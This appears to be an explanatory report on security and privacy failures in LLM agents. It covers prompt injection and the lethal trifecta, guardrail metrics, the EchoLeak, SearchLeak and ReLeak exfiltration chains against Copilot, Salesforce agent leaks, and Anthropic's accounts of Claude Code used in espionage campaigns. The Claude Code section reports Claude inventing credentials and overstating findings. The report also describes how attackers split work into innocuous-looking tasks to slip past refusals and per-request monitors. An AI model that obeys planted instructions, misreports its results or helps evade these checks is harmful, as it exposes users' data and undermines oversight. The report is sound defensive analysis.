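# Security and privacy gaps in LLM agents: guardrails, jailbreak monitoring and the protection of data in prompts

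## What an LLM agent is and how it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. An LLM agent combines such a model with ordinary software that acts on the model's output, so it can carry out a task in several steps using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. People use agents to write code, browse the web and handle correspondence. An agent often has access to private data, reads text from strangers and takes actions that affect the outside world, and this combination creates its security problems. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe a general trade-off in which every gain in flexibility, whether from more data sources, more tools, longer memory or plans that the model draws up itself, also gives attackers more opportunities.

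### The agent loop

An assistant might have tools to read its owner's mail, search the owner's files and send mail. The owner might ask it to answer a supplier's question about an order.

1. The software assembles the context, meaning all the text the model reads at a given step. At the start this holds the system prompt (the developer's instructions, normally hidden from the user), descriptions of the three tools, and the owner's request.
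2. The model's output is a request to open the supplier's latest mail. The software opens it and adds its full text to the context.
3. The software runs the model again on the longer context. This time the output is a file search for the order number, and the matching documents go into the context too.
4. The model's next output is a call to the sending tool, with a recipient and a text. The software sends the mail and adds a confirmation.
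5. The model writes a closing message to the owner, and the loop stops.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the same account of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model produces either a final answer or a tool request, and the surrounding software runs the tools. Each new context begins with the whole of the previous one, so the supplier's mail from step 2 is still there, along with the files from step 3, when the model writes the reply at step 4. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and Codex replaces the context with a shorter version only when it grows too long. A sentence written by a stranger can therefore influence an action many steps after the agent read it.

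Software first converts the entire context into tokens, which are whole numbers that index into a fixed vocabulary. The model then predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Developers label the parts of the context. OpenAI, for example, gives each message the role of system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority. But the model processes labels and contents as one sequence, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, and text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one. Training a model to give more weight to higher-priority parts reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, according to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

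Conventional software faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved this years ago by keeping the command separate from the typed-in data, so the database engine never treats the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may have no equivalent fix, because inside the model there is only ever a "next token". The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Some designs, such as CaMeL, separate instructions from data in the software around the model.

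Ignoring every instruction in a tool result would not work either. If the owner says "fill in whatever the supplier's form asks for", the supplier's text becomes a legitimate source of instructions. Wang and colleagues call tasks like this context-dependent. They found that many defences appear effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress instructions in tool results, but fail on tasks that need those instructions.

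### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Who causes it | Victim | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation; the model's provider | The limits set by the model's safety rules |
| Prompt injection | A third party who plants instructions in content the agent reads | The user, or the user's employer | Private data, or control over what the agent does |
| Prompt extraction | Usually a user | The developer | Confidential text in the context, above all the system prompt |
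| Accidental leakage | Nobody: the agent errs on an ordinary task | The person whom the data describes | Privacy |

People confuse jailbreaks and prompt injection more than any other pair of terms. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who take the two for the same thing tend to dismiss both, because they see a model that embarrasses its vendor as the vendor's problem. With prompt injection, however, the developer's own customers lose their data. The attacker also needs very little, and for the mail assistant, the owner's address is enough. Usage varies, and Kim and colleagues also count "direct" prompt injection, in which the malicious text arrives through the user's input. The narrower sense, which covers only third-party content, is more useful for agents because it makes clear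 who the victim is.

Prompt extraction matters because developers put business logic, safety policies and rules for tool use into system prompts. An attacker may recover the exact text or only its meaning, either with one question or by combining the answers to many harmless-looking ones. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) note that injection or jailbreak techniques can help with extraction, but that an attack that succeeds at one of the three does not necessarily succeed at another. Likewise, a filter that stops jailbreaks does not necessarily protect the system prompt.

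Accidental leakage is harder to identify, since the agent is doing what somebody asked and often sends true information to a real correspondent. Researchers usually judge it by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 idea that whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of the setting in which it takes place. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes such leakage as the right data going to the wrong recipient, or for the wrong purpose, or without the person's consent. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), someone in a personnel department asks an agent to send an update about a job candidate, and the agent draws on mail and documents to write a message that breaches those norms. Across the paper's tests, agents protected explicit identifiers such as credit card numbers far better than contextual details such as personal preferences.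 This is a problem for defenders because preferences lack the fixed format that lets a simple program search for card numbers.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's post lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Security specialists call the resulting data theft exfiltration, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed it. The mail assistant has all three capabilities, so an attacker can steal data through it even when every tool works as intended. The attacker sends it an email with planted instructions. When the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, that email enters the context, and the model follows the instructions, searches the files for something confidential, and emails the result to the attacker.

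Take away any one capability and the theft fails, each time at a different point:

- **No untrusted content.** The assistant opens mail only from senders whom the owner has approved. The planted text never reaches the context. The price is that it cannot answer a new customer, and an approved sender who forwards a stranger's message reopens the gap.
- **No private data.** The assistant has no file search and can open only the message at hand. The model may well obey the attacker and send a mail, but that mail has nothing of value in it.
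- **No way out.** The assistant can send only to approved addresses, or only after the owner has read the draft. The model may obey and may even collect the files, and there the attack stops.

Preventing an agent from sending data out takes more than blocking email. Willison points out that any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks.

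Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule, with a mail assistant as its main example. An agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session, and an agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The limit applies per session because the context carries over from step to step, and starting a fresh context removes what the agent has read. Meta also widens the third property to include changing anything, since a planted instruction to delete files does damage even if no data leaves. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the change and concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft.

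Neither version deals with the other failures in the table. An assistant that reads only trusted mail can still put a candidate's medical history into a message to the wrong colleague, and Meta says its rule does not address agent mistakes or excessive privileges. Human approval can also fail because people click through warnings without reading them.

### Where a guardrail can act

A guardrail is any check outside the model's own training that can block, change or escalate an input, an output or an action. It can sit at five points in the agent's loop. An input filter can scan the supplier's mail before the model reads it. An activation probe, a small classifier, can read the model's internal numerical states instead of its text while the model processes the mail. An output filter can examine what the model has written before anyone receives it. When the model calls a tool, the software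 can check the chosen tool, the recipient and the attachment against a set of rules before executing the call. A network firewall can refuse connections to unknown addresses, whatever the reason for them. A guardrail that scores what the model reads, writes or does while in use is called a runtime monitor.

Research covers these places unevenly. Wang and colleagues classified 41 published defences against prompt injection. Eighteen work on text going in or out, seven on the model itself (three of those by reading its internal states), and sixteen on the execution of actions. Fifteen of those sixteen protect the confidentiality of data, compared with only two of the other twenty-five, because data leaves through an action and a defence that follows actions can stop it. One such method is information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces rules about where labelled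 data may go. David C likewise advises developers to put most of their effort into fixed, non-LLM limits on what the system can do. For example, a rule that mail goes only to listed addresses holds even when the model fully follows the planted text.

This holds only if the mail has to pass through the rule. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) counted 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which of them a control covers from each position. A basic gateway between the agent and its remote tools can read the full content of a request, but it covers only one path. The agent software's own permission checks cover five. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13, but it records only low-level events, such as the opening of a file, without showing which tool or session they belong to. Even combined, controls above the kernel leave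 five paths uncovered. The mail assistant can therefore bypass a strict rule on its sending tool if it can also run a script that opens its own network connection.

Most of that map is based on analysis, since Toyoda and colleagues' test runs covered only four of the 15 paths. In those runs, the control they installed at the kernel position fell well short of its potential. Eight of 15 actions got past it, mostly because it did not monitor the relevant events.

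### Counting hits, false alarms and successful attacks

A guardrail in the right place must still classify content correctly. Suppose the assistant receives ten emails, four of which contain planted instructions, and an input filter keeps every email it flags from reaching the model.

| Mail | Planted instructions? | Flagged? | Attacker's goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier's invoice | no | no | – |
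| 2. Newsletter | no | no | – |
| 3. Stranger's enquiry | yes | yes | no |
| 4. Colleague's guide to mail forwarding | no | yes | – |
| 5. Job application | yes | no | yes |
| 6. Meeting invitation | no | no | – |
| 7. Parcel notice | yes | yes | no |
| 8. Customer complaint | no | no | – |
| 9. Conference flyer | yes | no | no |
| 10. Bank notice | no | no | – |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches, here two of four, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here one of six, or about 17%. The attack success rate describes the whole system and is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, here one of four, or 25%. The detector missed two attacks, but only one succeeded, since the model did not follow the instructions in mail 9.

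Real attacks are much rarer than four in ten, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. Among 10,000 emails with ten attacks, the filter above would catch five attacks and raise about 1,665 false alarms. A false positive rate of 1% would still produce about 100. Most detectors produce a score and let the operator pick the threshold, so the operator can usually increase recall by accepting more false alarms, or reduce false alarms by accepting lower recall. Recall or the false positive rate alone is therefore little help in judging a detector.

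Attackers can also try again. Willison is scornful of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, and the arithmetic supports him. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 64%. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drew a similar lesson from its experiments on agent hijacking and suggests testing attacks over multiple attempts.

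Real attempts are not independent, though, because an attacker can learn from each failure and improve the next attempt. A test with fixed attacks runs a list written beforehand, often without the particular defence in mind. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and adjusts after every refusal or failed try. A filter that recognises every attack on the list can therefore still miss a reworded one. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark built for this comparison, one classifier stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% succeed once the attacks adapted, though some defences that constrain the system as a whole still gave protection. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the 28.0% need not carry over to newer ones. The increase from zero is the more useful finding, since the agent and the classifier were the same in both tests. Even an adaptive test covers only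 the effort that the testers put in, and an attacker with more time or better knowledge of the defence may do better.

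## Data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mail, files, internal sites and chats that the employee can open, puts what seems relevant into the context, and writes an answer. The search includes mail from outside the company, so a stranger's text can end up in the context beside internal documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, showed that a stranger could use this to steal data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, and both companies made it public in June.

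### One email and an ordinary question

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public material, without running experiments. In their account, the attacker has no login and no access to Copilot, and can only send an employee an email that contains no malware. The employee only has to use Copilot occasionally for normal work, such as summarising recent mail. Nobody has to open the email or click on anything, which is why security specialists call the attack "zero-click".

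Copilot could not send mail by itself, but the researchers found that data could leave through the programs that display its answers. This gave the attack the third part of the lethal trifecta, a way to send data out. Once Copilot had retrieved the attacker's email, the instructions planted in it led the model to pick out sensitive material from the context and write it into the web address of an image. When the program displaying the answer tried to load the image, its request included the data.

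*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, says an attacker could have stolen anything in the model's context: the whole chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. What an attacker got would therefore have depended on the employee's question, and also on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email as relevant to it. Ravia's team got this to work for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how many emails an attacker would have had to send.

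### Three filters and their gaps

Three of Microsoft's controls stood between the email and the attacker's server.

The first was a classifier that scanned incoming text for prompt injection and kept suspicious text away from the model. It would have flagged crude attempts to give an AI orders, but the researchers' email read like a normal business request to the employee. The text alone often does not show whether a request is hostile, because the same sentence may be harmless from a manager and hostile from a stranger. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real injections on which to train such classifiers. More examples would raise recall but would not remove this ambiguity.

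The second control removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. A link can be written in several forms, and the filter recognised fewer of them than the program that displayed the answer, so links in the other forms reached the screen intact. The filter had the same gap for images, which matter more because a program loads them without waiting for a click. This mismatch was an ordinary programming mistake and, unlike the classifier's problem, can be fixed completely.

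The third was the browser's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the Copilot page may load images. It was meant to block requests to an attacker's server even if the server's address appeared in an answer. But the list allowed whole families of Microsoft domains, and some services on those domains would fetch any web address on request. The browser checked only its own connection, which went to Microsoft, and the Microsoft service then contacted the attacker's server. Ravia's team first used a SharePoint service that required the victim to accept an invitation, and later found one in Teams that required no action from the victim.

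Copilot's references to its sources might have alerted the employee, but the model writes those references itself, and the planted text could make it leave out the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would at most have noticed what looked like a broken image.

### Why the filters did not add up to a barrier

If three filters each stopped 90% of attacks and their misses were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. An adaptive attacker does far better, because a gap in a filter is usually systematic. The link filter, for example, missed certain forms of link every time. Once the researchers had found a reliable gap in each control, their attack could get past all three.

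They could also look for the gaps one at a time. Their first working version required a click on a link. Replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click, but the browser's list blocked the image. Using the SharePoint service got past the list but required an invitation, and using the Teams service removed that requirement. After each partial success, they could see what was left to solve. The effort was therefore closer to the sum of three searches than to the product that defenders hope for when they stack filters.

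None of the controls checked whether an outsider's text was directing internal data to an outside address, which is what made this a theft. The classifier had access only to the incoming text, the link filter only to the finished answer, and the browser only to the name of the destination. Ravia coined the term "LLM scope violation" for this kind of attack, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent.

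Layers still have some value, since each one slowed the researchers down. But a single complete control at the end of the chain would have been more effective than all three. If the browser's allowlist had contained no service that forwards requests, the zero-click version would have failed even with the first two filters defeated.

### Four more disclosures

Researchers have since published at least four more ways to take data out of Microsoft's assistants.

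| Flaw | Product | What the victim had to do | From report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | About four months |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Click a link | About five months |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Click a link | Fixed by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft Copilot | Follow a malicious link | About eight months |
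| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | From about one month to under four |

Dolev Taler of the data-security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft received the report in August 2025 and patched the flaw in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Taler then found that the same approach worked against the business version, despite its additional guardrails.

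That second flaw was SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) describes three successive weaknesses. First, Copilot treated text inside a link as instructions rather than just as a search term. Second, a safeguard that made Copilot's answers harmless took effect only once an answer was complete, while the browser was already displaying it piece by piece. Third, the browser's list of approved domains included a Bing image service that would fetch any address it received. This last weakness repeats the EchoLeak gap a year later in a different Microsoft service. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so software that screens links for fraud had no reason to block it.

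SearchLeak exposed anything the signed-in employee could search, including subject lines containing one-time passcodes and password-reset links, meeting details, and files such as earnings reports and salary information. An attacker could use the passcodes to get into other accounts. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection, which is closely related to SQL injection.

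Varonis also found CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301). Microsoft fixed it in August 2026, about eight months after the report, and told customers they did not need to take any action. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a chain of flaws that leaked sensitive data through malicious links and poisoned memory, which is planted text that the assistant stores and reads again later. Poisoned memory undermines Meta's Rule of Two, a defence that relies on a fresh start between sessions.

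ReLeak came from the team behind EchoLeak, now part of the network-security company Cato Networks. In December 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three separate zero-click chains. As with EchoLeak, the victim received an email, left it unread, and later asked Copilot a work question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, sets out the three ways by which confidential data then left:

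- **Images.** A Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the data. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
- **Generated files.** Copilot saved an office document containing a link loaded with data, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link. Microsoft fixed this on 11 November.
- **Code.** Copilot can run small programs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without network access. The researchers got past the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September.

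The team had reported all three between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft's injection classifier, the first control to fail against EchoLeak, blocked none of them. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made."

The list is not complete. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that begins with a malicious document, and Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers further flaws that Microsoft has patched. More researchers may be looking for flaws, and Copilot has more features than it did, so the growing list does not prove that it has become less safe. The added features do explain part of the growth, because Copilot's ability to write files and run code gave the ReLeak team two of its three ways to get data out.

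Researchers revealed all of these flaws through demonstrations, and no theft from a real customer is known for EchoLeak or ReLeak. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed this for EchoLeak, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato said the same about ReLeak. The lack of complaints from customers adds little support, because an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most a missing picture. Microsoft's server records are better evidence, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

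### Who rates the danger, and what they sell

The usual severity score runs from 0 to 10 and is based on fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a login. EchoLeak scored 9.3. Varonis called SearchLeak critical, but Microsoft scored it 6.5, a medium rating, noting that the attack required a click. The US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 on the basis that the attack required no action by the user. Microsoft's reading is better supported, since Varonis's own account, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), describes a one-click attack.

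The discoverer and the vendor also disagree less about severity than these numbers suggest. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical despite scoring it 6.5. Microsoft also labelled the code flaw in ReLeak critical, with a score of 8.6. A company that prioritizes fixes by score alone would have put SearchLeak well down its list, although Microsoft's label put it at the top.

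Aim, Cato and Varonis all sell security products, so they have an incentive to make flaws sound frightening, while Microsoft has an incentive to play them down. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's guardrail for "all AI agents" but gives no test results for it. The report also describes a complete compromise of Copilot's data integrity, although EchoLeak exposed data and did not alter it. The basic facts do not depend on how either side describes the flaws, because Microsoft acknowledged them and changed its service in response. Nobody has provided comparable evidence for the claims that a product would have prevented the flaws.

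### The same failure at Salesforce

Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, offers agents called Agentforce. In September 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, a zero-click attack on them. An outsider entered planted instructions in a public enquiry form, whose contents went directly into the customer records. When an agent later processed the record during routine work, it followed the instructions, looked up account data and sent it out. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity's demonstration took company names and deal sizes, but that the agent's search tool could also reach contacts and other records. Zenity informed Salesforce in June, and Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August.

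In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison describes an earlier Salesforce flaw from 2025, called ForcedLeak, in which attackers used the same kind of form. Salesforce's list of approved image domains still contained one whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce cleaned up the list and added a control called Trusted URLs, which stops agents from producing links to unapproved domains. SalesBleed got around that control through the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Looking up a name sends information out even if nobody opens the link.

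The pattern therefore extends beyond Microsoft. Both companies blocked the route for stealing data that researchers had shown them, and researchers found another. Zenity traces the risk to what is in effect the lethal trifecta, so it applies to any agent with those three capabilities. These cases don't show which vendor is safer, since the number of published flaws depends heavily on how many people look for them.

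### Tagging text by its source

Reddy and Gujral propose having Copilot tag text from outside the organisation and using the system prompt to instruct the model never to follow commands in tagged text. This separation is soft, not hard as they describe it, because it works only if the model obeys the system prompt. Tagging may well lower the attack success rate, but they did not measure by how much, so their paper supports it only as a reasonable idea.

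The paper's own assessment is also inconsistent. It says that separating trusted from untrusted content could have blocked EchoLeak, but its table matching eight remedies to the steps of the attack marks this remedy as failing against zero-click exfiltration. One passage mentions coverage "in our tests", although the authors state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. The table is best read as informed opinion. Its division of the remedies is still plausible. Those the authors expect to stop the final step all limit outgoing requests, except human review.

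### Giving the assistant less to work with

A stronger proposal applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. Copilot would sort its sources into levels of trust and answer each question from one level only. It would use internal sources by default and external mail only when the user asks for it. Copilot would then no longer use an outsider's email to answer a question about an internal project, and EchoLeak as the researchers built it would fail regardless of how the model behaved.

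Keeping external emails separate from internal data makes Copilot less useful. For example, Copilot needs both a supplier's email and the internal stock list to tell an employee whether the warehouse can meet the supplier's latest request. Microsoft has reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot in certain contexts, which leaves the choice to the customer.

The separation would also have to cover the conversation itself. If an employee discusses salaries with Copilot and then asks for a summary of a stranger's email in the same chat, the salaries are still in the context. The separation would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the planted instructions arrived as if they were the employee's own search and only internal data was involved. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss from that attack but not prevented it. Willison similarly advises that any password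 or key a programming agent can see should belong to a test account with a strict spending limit.

### Closing the exits

Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three dangerous capabilities to remove. The usual method is to restrict the agent to a list of approved destinations. Such lists have a poor record, both in Copilot and in the cases Willison collects.

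| Product | Control | Why data could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Approved domains for images | Services on approved domains passed requests on to other addresses |
| Salesforce Agentforce (2025) | Approved domains for images | Salesforce's list still included an expired domain |
| Superhuman, an email program | Approved domains for images | An approved Google domain also hosts forms that store what a visitor submits |
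| Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent | Approved domains for web traffic | Anthropic's own file service was on the list, and an attacker could have an account there |
| Antigravity, a Google programming tool | Approved domains for its browser | The default list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests |
| Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent | No approval needed for mail to the user's own inbox | Messages in the inbox could load images from outside |

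In most of these cases the control worked as specified, but the specification was wrong. A domain name identifies who runs a server, but not whether that server will forward a request to a stranger or store data where a stranger can collect it. Large companies' domains host many services, so approving a whole domain approves functions that nobody has examined. Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend lists of approved domains without wildcards, which are entries that cover an entire family of domains, and a single internal relay that checks every permitted request. A simpler protection for images is a chat window that loads no remote ones. This would have closed the zero-click route in EchoLeak and the image routes in SearchLeak and ReLeak, and a tool that mainly produces text would lose little by it.

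Anthropic took another approach with the tool that lets its Claude chatbot open web pages. Software around the model permits only addresses that exactly match one the user has typed or a web search has returned. The model therefore cannot compose a new address containing stolen data, even if an attacker has misled it. In July 2026 Willison described a loophole that the researcher Ayush Paul had found. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and the model's choice of links could reveal information to an attacker. Paul's test site obtained a user's name, home city and employer in this way. Anthropic removed the ability to follow such links, which closed the loophole but made the tool somewhat less convenient.

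A rule of this kind protects one tool and leaves open the other paths that Toyoda and colleagues counted. Even a complete ban needs testing, because the ReLeak team sent data out of Copilot's code sandbox although Microsoft's documentation described it as cut off from the network.

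## The espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In the Copilot and Agentforce cases, an outsider misled somebody else's assistant. An agent can also do damage by following its own user's instructions, if that user is the attacker. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works through a command line, so it can run the ordinary tools for testing and breaking into networks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against companies and government agencies. Anthropic's own report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

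The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

### What the agent did and what people decided

The attackers built a program around Claude Code that split an intrusion into small technical jobs, gave each job to an instance of Claude, stored the results and chose the next job. People picked the target. The Claude instances then mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Most of the software they used consisted of free tools that security testers also use.

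People still approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, the agent took two to six hours to extract data from a database, and the person's part took five to 20 minutes.

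Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This widely quoted figure is less certain than it looks. The report does not define a unit of work. Counted in hours, the two examples would put the human share anywhere between about 1% and 14%, so the estimate of 10 to 20% for people must be based on something else. Anthropic says it used the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, which a model provider can observe. It cannot observe the time the attackers spent away from Claude, for instance building their program. In its shorter summary, Anthropic credits the agent with 80 to 90% "of the campaign", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

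The summary first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. That is still far too fast for someone typing commands, which supports the main finding that software ran the intrusions with little human involvement.

Claude's own errors slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made results up, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle was not a designed safeguard, and an attacker can reduce it with a better model or an automatic check.

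### Harmless requests, harmful whole

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The operators got past this by lying about who they were and what the work was for, and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked routine. The program that held the overall plan ran outside the model, so the malicious purpose was not in Claude's context when it carried out the tasks.

This defeats any monitor that judges one request at a time. A company's own technicians ask for a list of the services running on a server, a test of whether a password works, or the tables in a database, and so do the testers whom companies pay to break in. An intruder makes the same requests without the owner's permission, and text alone cannot prove permission. Microsoft's injection classifier had a similar problem with the EchoLeak email, because whether the request was hostile depended on who had written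 it.

Refusing all such requests would take a useful tool away from defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. AISI found and fixed several, including one in its cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An attacker looking for the same mistake would have sent much the same requests.

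Combining evidence from many requests can help a monitor distinguish an intruder from an ordinary programmer. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder is 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary programmer to make each request. A single request is then very weak evidence, but fifty independent requests would multiply the odds of an intrusion by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, turning starting odds of one to 100,000 into about one to eleven. This method can't distinguish an intruder from a hired tester doing authorised work, because both are about equally likely to make each request. The ratio is close to 1, and fifty such ratios still multiply to about 1, so the monitor needs another kind of evidence.

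Scale can help distinguish an attack from legitimate security testing. A testing firm may well run many requests per second, but it would rarely probe technology companies, banks and foreign government agencies all at once. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the GTG-1002 attack eventually triggered detection. The company then took ten days to map the operation, during which it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

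Anthropic gives no starting date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group operated unnoticed. Detection came too late to prevent the successful intrusions. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and begun work on earlier detection, and researchers have tried activation probes for the same purpose.

### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic's 2025 account contains few technical details for a report on an intrusion. It lists no indicators of compromise, which are the network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that let other organisations search their own records for the same attacker. It also names no victims, though this omission is easier to defend because victims have reasons to stay anonymous. Outsiders therefore have to take on trust both the attribution to China and the claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the campaign's work.

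Anthropic has a commercial interest in the report, which argues that the abilities that helped the attackers also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense" and advises security teams to adopt AI. But a company gains little by admitting that a foreign state got its flagship coding product to break into computer systems, and the passages on invented credentials reflect poorly on the product. The basic story is credible, though the precise figures deserve less confidence.

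Anthropic published more in September 2026, when *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed indicators of compromise for several of its cyber cases. The National (2026) quotes an X user who dismissed it as "more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair for the numbers of victims and records, which mostly come from Anthropic alone. But at least one case has outside support, because Microsoft had described the same method of theft two months earlier, in attacks through hotel wifi.

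### From one group to many

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main finding on cyber attacks is that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI now supply much of the surrounding software that GTG-1002 had to develop.

| Group | Operators | Reach, according to Anthropic |
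|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies, probably the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and Europe; mail stolen from at least eight |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Data of about 200 customers taken through one software provider; over a terabyte taken from another company |
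| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted; over a dozen possible new software flaws found in one month |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations targeted, with internal access to at least 14 |

In the case in the last row, one person got into at least 14 organisations connected with European politics and built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer good evidence of how sophisticated the attacker is.

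Several groups had also found ways around the unreliability that hampered GTG-1002. GTG-50020's software retested each finding before adding it to a report, GTG-50029 had agents vet findings from different models, and GTG-10007 told its agents to require evidence. The Russian-speaking group GTG-20006 had agents rewrite any of its malicious programs that a security product recognised until the product no longer recognised it. As a result, defenders who rely on recognising known files gain much less time from each new detection than before.

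People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and arranged the payments. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. It says none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. That is true of the general methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. But the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites, and GTG-10007 was systematically searching for new flaws.

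Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and it sees only how Claude is used, so its report cannot show how common such misuse is or how Claude compares with other models.

The cases show why monitoring accounts individually is not enough. GTG-50029 ran its campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes with which paying customers connect their software to a model, and switched between keys so that its requests mixed with those of the rightful owners. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. GTG-1002 hid its purpose by dividing the work among requests, and a thief with many keys can also divide it among unrelated customers' accounts. To detect such a campaign as a whole, a provider has to link activity across accounts, for example through shared network addresses or similar working files.

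### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026
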